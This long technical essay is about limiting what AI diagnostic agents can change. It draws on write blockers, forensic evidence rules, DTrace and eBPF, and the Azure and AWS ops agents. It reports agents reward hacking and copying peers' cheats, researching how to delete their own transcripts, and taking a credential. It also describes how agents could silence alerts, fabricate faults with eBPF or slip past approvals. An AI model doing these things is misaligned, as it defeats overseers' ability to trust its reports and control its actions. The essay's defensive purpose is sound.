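For code, a simpler option is to run the proposal in a clean copy of the project with the original tests. The read-only condition in ImpossibleBench came close to this by restoring the tests before scoring. In *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) also protect the measurement and leave the training method unchanged. They attacked Harbor, a widely used framework for testing agents, and found weaknesses that would let an agent cheat. They then built an extension that blocked every attack they tried, though agents may find others.

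One of their tasks, training a language model from scratch, adds a different kind of check. The score depends on how well the model predicts the words of 4,007 private documents. A model with access to upcoming words would score very well, so it must also write the endings of 500 private passages, where those words aren't available. If it gets none right, the submission fails. To cheat, an agent would have to get past two measurements that are vulnerable to different tricks, and it can't edit either of them.

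Audit logs need the same protection, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts.

Agents can also learn to cheat by reading other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on 20,111 agents, some of which could read their teammates' earlier submissions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to read. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with no earlier submissions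 to read (70% versus 32%).

When a diagnostic agent takes over an unfinished investigation, this is a reason to give it the original logs and measurements but withhold an earlier agent's discredited repair. The engineers can archive that repair for their own review.

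## Write blockers and the rules of digital evidence

Giving a new agent the original logs helps only if nobody has altered them. The same is true of a disk that police seize as evidence. It may be the only record of what its owner did, and the defence may want its own expert to examine it. If the police examiner changes the disk, the defence's expert can't be sure which traces the owner left.

The usual solution is to read the disk through a write blocker, which prevents changes, and then work on a copy. The standards institute NIST tests these devices, and its testers found it surprisingly hard to say what a write blocker should do.

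### Between the computer and the drive

A computer controls a drive by sending it commands, such as a command to read a particular block of data. A hardware write blocker is connected between the computer and the drive, with a cable to each, so every command has to go through it. *A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices* (2006), a paper from NIST's forensic tool-testing project, describes what the blocker can do with each command.

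A write blocker can forward a command from the computer to the drive unchanged. It can substitute a different command, which is necessary when the computer's cable uses one protocol, such as USB, and the drive's cable uses another, such as ATA. It can simulate the command by answering the computer without contacting the drive. For example, *Testing Write Blockers* (Lyle, 2006) describes a blocker that collected the drive's identifying details when the power came on and returned them whenever the computer requested them. It can also refuse the command.

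When a blocker refuses a write, it may still report success to the computer, because some computers lock up if they receive an error. An examiner who knows this can allow for it. An AI agent that received the same reply might report a repair that never happened, so investigators would need a separate record of refused writes.

Blockers are necessary because operating systems write to disks without any request from the user. NIST's testers attached a protocol analyser, which records the commands sent over a cable, and then started and shut down nine operating systems. Windows XP Pro sent 967 write commands while booting and 272 while shutting down. A desktop version of Red Hat Linux sent 763 while booting and 186 at login. Two versions of DOS sent none. The BIOS, the built-in software that runs before the operating system loads, also sent none on the three computers the testers tried.

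Forensic Control's *ACPO Guidelines & Principles Explained* (2026), written by a former examiner at London's Metropolitan Police, describes a typical case in which a well-meaning IT manager switched on a seized computer to see what was on it. By the time the examiner received it, the operating system had updated timestamps and sometimes overwritten areas that still held deleted files. The author now sells forensic services and is relying on memory, but NIST's counts make the account plausible.

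A write blocker can also be a program on the examiner's computer. Lyle reports NIST's tests of HDL, a software blocker from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Version 0.4 blocked the basic write command but not the "extended" one, which was the only write command Lyle recorded from EnCase, a popular forensic program. Later versions blocked both. Programs running under DOS could also bypass the BIOS service that HDL monitored by sending commands straight to the drive's controller. Software on the computer can't bypass a hardware blocker this way, because the blocker sits on the only path to the drive.

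### What counts as a write

NIST's first draft required a write blocker to block all write commands. This fails because the command SECURITY ERASE UNIT can wipe a drive but doesn't have "write" in its name. Lyle lists several other such commands, including ones that format part of a drive or replace its internal software. An agent's permissions can fail in the same way if they depend on the names of operations.

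The second draft replaced "write commands" with "modifying commands". NIST counted an operation as modifying if it met any of these conditions:

- it directly changes the drive
- it could change the drive
- it is a necessary step before a change
- the specification for the interface does not define it
- it changes how the drive appears to the computer
- it changes any of the drive's adjustable settings

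The third condition covers operations that are harmless on their own. Lyle's list of unsafe commands includes SECURITY ERASE PREPARE, which prepares the drive for the erase command but doesn't erase anything itself. The PocketOS agent took a similar step when it read a working token.

The fourth condition deals with unknown commands. A list of dangerous commands goes out of date as the ATA standard changes. There are 256 possible command codes, and the seventh version of the standard defined only about 70 for general use. More than 30 others from earlier versions had become obsolete. NIST traced 21 commands with "write" in their names through the seven versions, and only four appeared in all of them.

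Lyle describes two ways to design a blocker. The first blocks commands known to be unsafe and allows everything else, so it can always read a drive, even with newly introduced commands, but it also lets new write commands through. The second allows only commands known to be safe, so it always stops writes but can't use new read commands. NIST's definition treats undefined commands as modifying, which pushes designers towards the second approach. That seems right for evidence, since an examiner can usually fix a failed read by updating the blocker, while overwritten data may be gone for good. It also seems right for a diagnostic agent, which can ask for permission to run an unfamiliar query.

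The second draft still wrongly assumed that a blocker either passes on the computer's command or stops it. A blocker that translates from USB to ATA instead generates a new command for the drive, so a rule about the commands it receives doesn't cover that one.

The final version prohibits the blocker from transmitting any modifying operation to the drive at any time during operation, whatever the computer has sent. Because the rule applies to what reaches the drive, it also covers commands that the blocker generates itself. The same approach would suit a service that turns an agent's plain-language requests into system commands, since the service could translate a harmless request into a harmful command.

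Real blockers don't follow the definition exactly. Lyle recorded one that sent the drive a SET FEATURES command at power-on, although he lists that command as unsafe. It was probably harmless, since the BIOS in ordinary computers uses it to select how the drive transfers data. The blocker also let the computer change the drive's apparent size temporarily, but not permanently. The designers seem to have cared mainly about lasting changes, which is sensible as long as examiners know about the exceptions.

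Another blocker went further and let through the command for replacing a drive's internal software, undocumented commands specific to particular drive models, and an obsolete formatting command that could erase information on older drives. Lyle thought these unlikely to matter in practice, partly because replacing the internal software takes knowledge that is not generally available. That reasoning depends on what people are likely to do, so relying on it protects the drive less than blocking the commands would.

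### Returning the data faithfully

A blocker that refused every command would satisfy the rule but be useless, so NIST added three requirements. The blocker must return the data the computer requests. It must not alter information that affects access to the drive, such as its size. It must also pass on any error the drive reports.

These requirements protect the investigation from false findings, which can occur even when the evidence is unchanged. If a blocker understated the size of a drive, the examiner's copy would omit the end of the drive but might still look complete. If the blocker hid a read error, a damaged area could look like an empty one. A read-only log search can mislead an agent in the same way. If the search silently stops after the first thousand lines and the relevant entry is on line 1,200, the agent might report that the event never happened.

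### Testing a write blocker

The obvious way to test a write blocker is to try to write to a protected drive and see whether anything changes. Testers usually compare hashes from before and after the attempt. A hash is a short value that a program calculates from all the data on the drive. Changing even one bit produces a different hash, so matching hashes indicate that the data is the same.

NIST uses four methods, depending on whether the testers have a protocol analyser and a command generator, which is software that can send commands ordinary programs might never use.

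| Method | Where the commands come from | How testers check the result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Ordinary operating systems and forensic tools | They compare hashes from before and after | They don't know which commands the software sent |
| Observational | Ordinary operating systems and forensic tools | A protocol analyser records what reaches the drive | It covers only the commands this software happens to send |
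| Indirect | A command generator | They examine the drive for changes | It misses commands that have no visible effect on this drive |
| Detailed | A command generator that tries every feasible code | A protocol analyser records what reaches the drive | It requires both pieces of equipment |

A faulty write blocker can pass a test that only compares hashes. Suppose the test drive supports only the first four versions of ATA, and the blocker stops only the write commands in the first five. If a computer sends a write command from version six, the blocker will let it through, but the old drive won't recognise it. The data on the drive doesn't change, so the hashes match and the blocker passes. If an examiner then used the blocker with a newer drive, the same command could overwrite evidence. A protocol analyser would have caught the fault because it records the command whether or not the drive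 acts on it.

In *An Alternate Methodology for Validating Hardware Write Block Devices*, Livelsberger (2012) found a real fault of this kind. He wrote programs that sent a drive many different read and write commands. Each write command targeted its own location, so any change on the drive would identify the command responsible. He tested three blockers from three leading manufacturers. With one of them, the same location kept changing because the blocker let through a command called WRITE 16 when connected by USB.

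Every operating system he had tested used WRITE 10 instead, so an ordinary test would probably have missed the fault. The blocker was running software from 2008, and the fault had been fixed by the time he presented his results. He was not very worried, because blockers also label the drive as read-only and modern operating systems try not to write to drives labeled that way.

That is reasonable reassurance when an examiner is using standard forensic tools, but less so when an AI agent can write and run its own programs. Livelsberger's test software used a Linux feature for sending raw commands to a drive, and the data still got through. An agent with permission to use that feature could do the same, so its enforcement point has to withstand commands that normal software never sends.

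A blocker that passes its tests may also stop working later. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), the statutory code for England and Wales, warns that an update to a tool's built-in software can accidentally enable it to write. The code requires laboratories to assess the risk of any proposed change, since even a small patch can affect another tool that uses the output and lead, for example, to a plausible but wrong date.

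### Copies, originals and hashes

With the blocker in place, the examiner makes an image, normally a copy of the whole drive, including areas where deleted files may survive. If the image's hash matches the original's, the copy is exact. The examiner then seals the original and works on the copy.

Imaging makes it much easier to separate the two kinds of privilege. A tested tool can observe the original once, and an AI agent can then have broad intervention privileges over a disposable copy. The agent can start programs, open suspicious files or boot the copied operating system. If it ruins the copy, the examiner can make another from a master image, provided the agent cannot change the master or the stored hashes.

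A matching hash shows only that the data did not change between the two calculations. If the IT manager boots the computer on Monday and the examiner calculates the first hash on Tuesday, every later hash can match even though all the copies contain the changes made by booting. The hash also can't show who created a file or why.

### The four ACPO principles

In Britain, the best-known rules for handling digital evidence come from the Association of Chief Police Officers, or ACPO. According to SCL's *Computer forensics and the ACPO guide*, written by someone who worked on the original, the drafting group submitted it for approval in March 1998. The fifth version, Williams (2012), *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence*, sets out four principles:

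1. The police, and anyone working for them, should not change data that a court may later rely on.
2. Anyone who finds it necessary to access original data must be competent to do so, and able to explain in evidence the relevance and effects of what they did.
3. Investigators should keep a record of every process they apply to the evidence. An independent third party should be able to examine those processes and get the same result.
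4. The person in charge of the investigation is responsible for making sure that everyone follows the law and these principles.

A write blocker helps meet the first principle, and ordinary logging software can meet much of the third. The second and fourth need a person. An AI agent's own explanation may be worth as little as the PocketOS confession, so someone who understands the agent's tools would have to explain what those tools do.

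Forensic Control similarly notes that a company's IT staff may be technically able to open a seized device but unable to explain the forensic consequences under cross-examination. It also reports that courts have excluded evidence because the documentation was poor, even though the technical work was sound. A breach does not automatically lead to exclusion. The court considers how much the breach affected the evidence, and may admit the evidence but give it less weight.

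### When observation disturbs the evidence

The first principle is easiest to follow when the computer is already off, and Williams tells officers never to switch it on. If the computer is already on, they should photograph the screen and avoid the keyboard and mouse. If they decide to move the mouse to wake the screen, they should record the time and what they did.

They should also avoid shutting the computer down in the normal way, because this changes stored data and could trigger a program that wipes the disk. The standard procedure is to pull the power cable out of the computer rather than the wall, because a backup supply might otherwise keep the computer running.

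This protects the disk but loses whatever is in memory, which may include the list of running programs, open network connections and unsaved conversations. If the disk is encrypted, cutting the power may also leave investigators unable to read it. Investigators can preserve this evidence only by using the running computer, and Williams states that doing so will cause changes.

As with the payment service, the most volatile evidence should come first. The training organisation SANS gives a seven-step order:

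1. the processor's registers and cache
2. network tables, the list of running processes and statistics from the core of the operating system
3. memory
4. temporary files and swap space, which is disk space used as extra memory
5. data on the hard disk
6. logs stored on other machines
7. archives

In practice, Williams recommends copying memory first. Any other tool has to load into memory to run, so it is likely to overwrite part of what the examiner wants to capture. A good copy of memory may also contain much of the second item, including the process list and network connections, so the examiner doesn't need to run a separate tool for each.

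The examiner first decides whether live collection is necessary and safe. They then note the serial number of a USB stick, so that its traces will be recognisable later, and plug it in. The stick contains a prepared script and a few trusted tools. The script saves its output to the stick, because writing to the suspect's disk could destroy evidence there. The examiner checks the output on a separate computer, then immediately cuts the power to the suspect's computer.

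Examiners can also study a tool's "footprint" in advance, for example by running it on a test computer and recording every change. This makes contamination much less harmful. If a tool always creates the same two entries, a later examiner who finds them can attribute them to the investigation. *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection*, from the US working group SWGDE, warns that live collection can create evidence as well as alter it, and tells examiners to document this.

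Weaker conditions have therefore replaced strict non-interference. Whoever disturbs the system must be competent, have a good reason, know the likely effects and record what happened. The process is only partly repeatable. Another expert can analyse the saved copy of memory and should get the same result, but cannot repeat the capture, because that state of the computer no longer exists. If the capture tool made an error, there may be no original to check the copy against.

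This is a good reason not to let an AI agent improvise when collecting evidence. Williams recommends a script because it makes collection consistent and reduces mistakes. In the payment example, a tested script could copy the service's memory as soon as the alert fired, before the agent ran its first query. The agent could then explore the copy freely.

Williams notes that a company often can't shut down its servers for an investigation, so examiners commonly install software that copies the data over the network. Logging in to a router may add an entry to its log, which violates the first principle. But an examiner who has already learned how the logging works can account for the entry and comply with the second principle.

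### Criticism and current rules

Horsman (2020), in *ACPO principles for digital evidence*, questions whether the principles are still wholly valid, given how much technology has changed and how rarely anyone has re-evaluated them. He proposes eight revised principles. His criticism is fair at least of the first principle, which reads like an absolute ban on changing evidence. A reader has to turn to the second principle and an appendix to learn that examiners routinely change evidence when they capture memory. The first principle also fits data on remote servers poorly, since Williams accepts that investigators may be unable to make an image and may have to access the original directly.

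The principles have nevertheless outlasted ACPO, which disbanded in 2015. According to a police catalogue, the guide (ACPO 2012) is live, and a standards board reviewed it in March 2021 and found it dated but still relevant. Forensic Control calls the principles the working standard for most British cases, but this is incomplete for criminal cases in England and Wales, where the Forensic Science Regulator's code has had statutory force since October 2023. The code's current version took effect in October 2025.

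The code covers capturing data from disks and volatile memory. Laboratories generally have to validate their methods and be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. When they copy a drive, they may need to consider risks such as altering the data, copying it incompletely and wrongly concluding that the drive is unreadable. NIST's additional requirements address failures like the last two.

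The code also lets less specialised staff, such as frontline police officers, collect data with a "kiosk", a standard tool that specialists have configured centrally and locked down. The force doesn't need separate accreditation for every kiosk if it meets certain conditions, such as accreditation for the original method, training and regular audits. This resembles capability scoping for an AI agent, because the user gets a few tested operations and someone else controls the configuration.

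The code's advice on CCTV recorders shows why no device is safe for every investigation. Switching on a recorder may cause it to overwrite its oldest footage. Connecting a write blocker between the recorder's disk and main board can make the footage inaccessible, on some recorders permanently. Some solid-state drives clear deleted data whenever they have power, and a write blocker can't prevent this because the drive needs no command from the computer to do it.

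Even perfectly preserved evidence can support a bad conclusion. Williams gives the example of a defendant's fingerprint on a bottle at a crime scene, which may mean little if somebody else could have carried the bottle there. The Forensic Science Regulator says experts who infer a phone's location from mobile network records should not call their findings "consistent with" a scenario unless they also give all the other scenarios that would fit. Under that rule, if the agent investigating the payment service had called the fall in latency consistent with a shortage of database connections, it would also have had to name the faulty cache.

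## DTrace and eBPF: tracing a running system

To find out why some payments take two seconds and others take 20 milliseconds, engineers have to watch the payment service as it runs. They can't seal it and work on a copy, as an examiner can with a disk, because customers are using it. They can copy its memory, but the copy preserves only a single moment.

Tracing tools make the program, or the operating system beneath it, run a few extra instructions at chosen points, for example to record the time or add one to a count. Inserting these instructions changes the running code, so a tracing tool can't leave the system unaltered as a write blocker does. The tool's designers can only limit what the extra instructions do.

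### How DTrace works

Sun Microsystems built DTrace to trace live machines running its Solaris operating system. In *Dynamic Instrumentation of Production Systems*, Cantrill, Shapiro and Leventhal (2004) required that DTrace add no overhead while switched off and that nobody be able to crash the system by misusing it.

In DTrace, a probe is a point in the code where tracing can happen. Even the smallest systems had about 30,000 of them in the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Sun's SPARC processors, tracing the start of a kernel function works like this:

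1. DTrace replaces one of the function's instructions with a jump to its own code.
2. When the processor reaches the jump, DTrace turns off interrupts, the signals that would make that processor switch to other work.
3. DTrace checks any condition the engineer has set, such as "only for the payment service", and records the requested data if the condition holds.
4. It turns interrupts back on, runs the instruction it replaced and returns to the function.

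Engineers write the conditions and actions in a small language called D. A D program can only branch forwards, so it has no loops and can't run forever. Ordinary actions can't write to kernel memory. If the program divides by zero or reads an invalid address, DTrace abandons that step and reports the error.

DTrace also blocks reads from the addresses that the kernel reserves for hardware devices, because reading from a device can have dangerous side effects. A rule that allowed every read and blocked every write would not prevent those side effects.

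When DTrace runs out of space for records, it counts the ones it drops. An agent using DTrace should report that count, since a trace with missing records can mislead in the same way as a log search that silently stops early.

### Destructive actions

Some DTrace actions are designed to change the system. Oracle's *Solaris Dynamic Tracing Guide* calls them destructive and lists ones that stop a process, write to its memory, run a shell command or crash the machine. They have legitimate uses, such as stopping a program at the moment it goes wrong so that an engineer can save its memory. DTrace performs them only if the engineer has explicitly enabled them, with a command-line option or a line in the tracing program.

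This protects well against accidents, but an agent that writes its own tracing programs can also enable destructive actions. Cantrill and colleagues note that these actions require sufficient privileges, and that an administrator can disable them entirely. Oracle recommends the kernel setting that disables them only for regaining control of a runaway trace, but keeping them disabled seems sensible wherever an agent does the tracing, provided the agent can't change the setting.

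Oracle's list also includes chill, which makes the processor wait for a chosen number of nanoseconds. It changes no data, but engineers can use it to expose timing faults, and Oracle warns that it can have unexpected effects across the system. DTrace limits the waiting to 500 milliseconds in any second on each processor.

Every ordinary probe also delays the processor, though usually for much less time. A two-microsecond delay has the same effect on a program whether or not anyone intended it, so a tracing tool may still disturb what it measures even if administrators bar it from making any deliberate change.

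### What the eBPF verifier checks

Linux has a similar technology called eBPF, which lets engineers load small programs into the running kernel. DTrace catches many errors while a tracing program runs, but Linux does most of its checking beforehand, with a component called the verifier.

The verifier follows every path through the program and tracks the values each variable could have, as eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains. Suppose a variable is between 10 and 30, and the program branches on whether it is greater than 20. The verifier follows one path with values from 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30. If both paths use the variable to pick an item from a list numbered 0 to 24, the second could run past the end, so the verifier rejects the program. It also rejects programs that might read memory they haven't set, fail to release a lock, or never finish.

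A program that passes these checks should not crash or hang the kernel, but it can still do more than observe. Programs can call helpers, which are functions that the kernel provides. According to Linux kernel documentation, the verifier guarantees only that each call has valid arguments. At least two helpers can change what the system does.

The first, bpf_probe_write_user, writes to the memory of a running program. According to eBPF Docs' *bpf_probe_write_user*, it is meant to "debug, divert, and manipulate" cooperative programs. Kernel developer Daniel Borkmann describes a tracing program that used it to redirect network traffic by rewriting a connection's details as the application opened the connection.

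The second, bpf_override_return, skips a kernel function and returns a value chosen by the tracing program. Engineers use it to test how software handles errors. An agent could use it to make a working component appear to fail, then cite the resulting error messages, which would be genuine, as evidence of a fault it had fabricated. According to eBPF Docs' *bpf_override_return*, Linux restricts this helper to kernels built with a particular option and to functions that developers have marked as suitable.

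The memory-writing helper requires administrator rights, and Borkmann later put it under the kernel's lockdown mode, which can restrict even administrators. Linux also used to print a warning whenever somebody loaded a program that used the helper. Marco Elver (2024) wrote a patch to remove the warning, arguing that it confused administrators who had valid uses for the helper and had brought no real benefit. A maintainer accepted the patch the same day (patchwork-bot+netdevbpf, 2024). The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* still describes the warning, but security teams can't use it to detect the helper on newer kernels.

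### The probe effect

In *A debugger for concurrent programs*, Gait (1985) defined the probe effect as the possibility that a debugger hides synchronization errors in the program under study. A concurrent program runs several threads, or sequences of instructions, at once. A synchronization error occurs when one thread should wait for another but doesn't. Cantrill and colleagues use "probe effect" more broadly, for any effect that tracing has on the system.

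Suppose one thread of the payment service writes an amount into a shared record and another thread reads it, but the programmer forgot to make the reader wait for the write. The write finishes between 4 and 10 microseconds after the request arrives, with every time in that range equally likely. The reader always looks at 9 microseconds, so it finds an empty record whenever the write finishes later, which happens in one request out of six.

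An engineer now traces ten function calls in one of the two threads, all before the write or the read. The table uses the overheads per call that Nitu, Songara and colleagues (2026) measured on Linux in *Argus*: 49 nanoseconds to count a call with eBPF, 201 nanoseconds to time it with eBPF, and 11.9 microseconds to trace it with ftrace, another Linux tool.

| Tracing method | Added delay (microseconds) | Failure rate with the writer traced | Failure rate with the reader traced |
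|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17% | 17% |
| eBPF, counting calls | 0.49 | 25% | 9% |
| eBPF, timing calls | 2.01 | 50% | 0% |
| ftrace | 119 | 100% | 0% |

Tracing the writer exposes the error but tracing the reader hides it, so an agent that timed the reader's calls for an hour would find no empty records and might report that the fault had gone away. If the engineer slowed both threads equally, the failure rate would stay at 17%, but every payment would take slightly longer.

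*Tracing and its observer effect on concurrency*, a study of programs on the Java virtual machine, similarly argues that the uniformity of tracing overhead is important and underappreciated. It warns that tracing can change the order in which tasks run, which under certain conditions could lead to deadlock, where threads wait for each other indefinitely.

The probe effect doesn't ruin every investigation. Gait planted synchronization errors in some example programs and did not find that the effect limited his debugger's ability to locate them. However, planted errors may be easier to find than accidental ones.

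### How much tracing costs

Tracing uses a share of processor time roughly equal to the number of traced calls per second multiplied by the seconds it adds to each call. Nitu and colleagues' benchmark called one kernel function 2.6 million times in three seconds. Based on the per-call times they measured, counting those calls would add about 4% to the processor time, and timing them would add about 17%. Tracing them with ftrace would take about 31 seconds of processor time, ten times as long as the original run.

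The same timing probe would add only 0.02% overhead on a function that the payment service called 1,000 times a second. An agent could therefore count a function's calls first, which adds little overhead, and use the count to decide whether timing them would slow the service too much.

DTrace also takes time to set up its probes before any data arrives, and this time can grow with the number of probes (Gregg, 2011, *dtrace pid provider overhead*).

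Oracle warns that enabling millions of probes in an application can slow it drastically, but tells engineers not to hesitate to enable many if they need them, because it says this will never crash the machine. That is poor advice for a payment service, because payments might slow enough to restart the cycle of repeated requests even if the machine stayed up.

### Reducing the disturbance

Sampling is one way to limit the overhead. The tool interrupts the processor at fixed intervals and records what it is doing, so the overhead depends on the sampling rate and not on how often the program calls a function. At 100 samples a second and 10 microseconds per sample, sampling takes 0.1% of one processor's time. In the payment example, the samples would probably reveal the garbage collection. But, as Nitu and colleagues point out, samples of processor use can't measure how long a thread waits, so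 they would help little in checking whether payments were queuing for database connections.

Engineers can also set a limit on tracing overhead and have software enforce it. For example, the tracing tool could turn off the probes that add the most overhead whenever payments took longer than a set time. This protects customers better than asking an agent to be careful. But it leaves gaps in the trace when the service is slowest, so the tool needs to record when it turned those probes off.

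Comparing traced and untraced runs can show whether tracing changed the result, provided the result can be measured without the trace, for example by counting completed payments. Small effects take many requests to detect. In the example above, counting the writer's calls raised the failure rate from 17% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an engineer would need nearly 400 requests with tracing and as many without.

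The least disruptive option is often to use telemetry that the system already emits. Producing these logs, metrics and regular samples uses some resources, but about the same amount before, during and after an incident, so an investigation adds no load to the service itself. The telemetry also covers the period before the alert, which a trace started afterwards can't. And an agent that only queries stored telemetry needs no permission to trace.

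The drawback is that somebody must decide in advance what to record. Cantrill and colleagues describe an investigation that combined both approaches. A Sun server with about 170 users was sluggish, and its existing counters showed unusually many cross-calls, in which one processor makes another run a function. The counters couldn't show which program was responsible. A short DTrace program traced the cross-calls to the software that drew users' screens, and further traces led to a stock-ticker applet. Six copies were each creating and destroying a resource-intensive graphics object 100 times a second. Stopping them reduced cross-calls by 64%.

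### Agents that write tracing programs

Argus, the system that Nitu and colleagues built at ETH Zürich, gives much of this work to an AI agent. Argus first measures a workload on an idle machine. The agent then writes an eBPF program to time parts of the kernel while something else disturbs the workload. If the verifier rejects the program, the agent uses the error message to fix it. Argus compares the new timings with the idle ones, and where they differ greatly, the agent writes a more detailed probe for that part of the kernel.

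Over 60 runs, Argus identified the wrong code path as the cause once. Without the idle measurements, it made this mistake 19 times, even though the agent could still write and run probes. An agent that relied only on the model's general knowledge was wrong 27 times and sometimes named kernel functions that don't exist. Giving that agent a map of real kernel functions stopped it from inventing function names, but it was then wrong 31 times.

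The experiment used only five workloads and four kinds of disturbance, so the exact rates may not carry over to production. Argus can also report that it found no bottleneck, which is useful, but this covers only the paths on its map. For one workload in a separate case study, it found no bottleneck in any of the three runs because the delay was spread across paths that the map left out.

Because Argus also traces the workload on the idle machine, a constant delay from its probes should largely cancel out when it compares the timings, but a change in thread order would not. A company also can't easily make its payment service idle, though telemetry from an ordinary day could serve as a rougher reference.

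As Nitu and colleagues describe it, Argus loads any program that the verifier accepts, which is too permissive for a production system. A safer design would have the agent submit its programs to a separate loading service and give administrator rights only to that service. The service could check which helpers a program calls, because each helper has a fixed number in the compiled code. Linux developers keep adding functions that eBPF programs can call, so the service should accept only helpers known to be harmless, just as a cautious write blocker allows only known commands.

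Even with that service, tracing could do harm, because tracing programs can use permitted helpers to read any memory on the machine, which may include working passwords and tokens. The service would therefore also have to limit what an agent can read. Otherwise, the agent could obtain a credential like the one at PocketOS without changing anything.

Engineers can also use eBPF to watch the agent. *Agent-Warden (2026)* uses it inside the kernel to track the processes and files involved in an agent's work. The resulting record doesn't depend on the agent's own report of what it did, as long as the agent lacks the administrator rights to switch the monitor off.

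## Azure SRE Agent, AWS DevOps Agent and on-call practice

Tracing takes time, which engineers may not have while a payment service is down. The first person to deal with an outage is usually the on-call engineer, who has to respond to alerts at any hour. Unlike a forensic examiner, who only has to find out what happened, the on-call engineer also has to get the service working again, sometimes before anyone knows what is wrong. Microsoft and Amazon now sell agents that help with both diagnosing the problem and restoring the service.

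### The order of work in an outage

Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) tells engineers in a major outage to get the service working as well as possible, for example by sending traffic to healthy machines or turning off a feature to reduce the load, and to resist the urge to find the root cause first. It adds that they can still save logs and other evidence along the way.

These aims conflict mainly when the repair destroys evidence. If only a restart will help the payment service, somebody has to decide whether copying its memory first is worth another minute or two of failed payments. It often is, because a fault nobody understands can come back.

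The book also lets many engineers investigate an incident, but it allows only the operations team to change the system. Otherwise, one engineer might restart a server while another is measuring it.

Sometimes the engineer on call lacks the permission needed for a repair. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), also from Google, describes "breakglass" access, which bypasses the normal permission checks in an emergency. It recommends that companies restrict this access to very few people, monitor every use closely and test it regularly. Companies can also grant permissions that expire after a short time. Both measures let companies limit everyday permissions while still allowing engineers to make urgent repairs.

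### A restart in Azure

Suppose the payment service runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and a latency alert starts Azure SRE Agent. The agent has its own account, called a managed identity. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, the customer chooses which resource groups (named collections of servers, databases and so on) the agent covers and gives it one of two permission levels. A Reader agent can view those resources and query their logs and metrics, while a Privileged agent can also change the resources.

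For every operation, the system checks whether the agent's identity has the necessary role. An agent at either permission level can read the payment logs, but if a Reader agent tries to restart the service, Azure returns an authorization error. The agent then asks to use a user's permissions, which Microsoft calls the on-behalf-of flow. If the user agrees, the command runs again with that user's credentials. Only someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role and a work or school account can agree.

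There is also a setting for whether the agent must wait for approval. In Review mode it proposes a change and waits, while in Autonomous mode it makes the change and reports it afterwards. Together the two settings produce three outcomes for the restart:

| Permission level | Run mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Either | Azure refuses the agent's own credential. The restart goes ahead only if an administrator lends theirs. |
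| Privileged | Review | The agent's credential would work, but Microsoft's software waits for an administrator's approval. |
| Privileged | Autonomous | The agent restarts the service and then reports it. |

The agent's credential therefore enforces the separation only at the Reader level, and only until an administrator temporarily grants the agent a stronger one. If a bug skipped the approval step for a Privileged agent in Review mode, nothing else would block the restart.

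Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review mode for production incidents, but the default is less cautious. Although new agents start in Review, incident response plans, which tell an agent how to handle particular alerts, default to Autonomous. A team that chose the Privileged level and accepted the default for its plan would have no separation between observation and intervention privileges.

A team that wants to prevent an agent from ever acting may have trouble finding the right setting. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* mentions a ReadOnly mode for this, but the page on run modes lists only two other modes. The team would do best to choose the Reader level, have the agent attempt a restart, and refuse its request for borrowed permissions.

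### What a Reader agent can change

Even a Reader agent has one significant intervention privilege. Every Azure SRE Agent receives the Monitoring Contributor role, which lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings. The role covers the whole subscription, which can contain many resource groups.

Microsoft says the agent needs this access to acknowledge and close alerts as it handles them. But the agent could also silence the latency alert by raising its threshold while payments were still slow. This is the same weakness as letting a coding agent edit its own tests. Microsoft says customers can block the agent from whole resource groups but can't remove individual permissions, so the safest course may be to keep at least one alert somewhere the agent can't access.

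Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* says Azure SRE Agent automatically logs everything it does to Application Insights, an Azure monitoring service. Since the agent can change monitoring settings across the subscription, a cautious team would keep this log in a different subscription, or at least check that the agent can't redirect or disable it.

Review mode requires approval for changes to Azure infrastructure, but the agent can still send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval unless the customer adds further rules.

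### Borrowed permissions

The on-behalf-of flow works much like breakglass access, since it grants extra permission for a particular need and leaves a record. How long the permission lasts is less clear. Microsoft's *Security overview* says the system does not keep the user's credentials after the operation. But the permissions page says the system stores an encrypted token with the approval record and, in a "deep investigation", reuses that token for every operation in the task.

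If the second description is right, an administrator who approves one query of a restricted log may also be supplying the credential for a later restart. The restart should still need its own approval in Review mode, but it might not in Autonomous mode. Until Microsoft clarifies which description is correct, administrators should probably assume that the agent can use their permissions for the whole investigation.

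The approval flow also depends on who the administrators are. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes a Standard User role, meant for first responders, that allows them to request repairs but not approve them, while administrators can do both. Whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an administrator, and the portal offers the role to people who already have broad rights over the agent's Azure resource. In a small team, the engineer who requests a repair may well be the one who approves it.

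Scheduled tasks seem to offer a way around approval. A Standard User who creates a task through the API can't give it more autonomy than the agent's overall setting allows. But Microsoft says that this restriction applies only at creation, and that later updates keep the task's existing mode. Standard Users can also edit tasks, so it appears that one could rewrite an Autonomous task that an administrator created, and a Privileged agent would carry out the new instructions without approval.

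Microsoft handles the agent's own credentials more carefully. A separate service gives each tool call a single-use token, which never enters the text the model reads. This would stop the agent from picking up those tokens the way the PocketOS agent picked up Crane's, but it could still read a password a developer had left in a log.

### Whether the AWS agent can make changes

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar product, AWS DevOps Agent, which it recently renamed AWS Ops Agent. In June 2026, AWS said that the agent's tools could not alter resources, except by opening tickets and support cases. On 25 August, according to AWS's *What's new*, it introduced "directed actions", which are off by default and let the agent create and modify resources at an operator's request. By 2 December, according to AWS's *Document history*, the agent could also carry out a repair plan one stage at a time,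 with options to stop it or roll it back.

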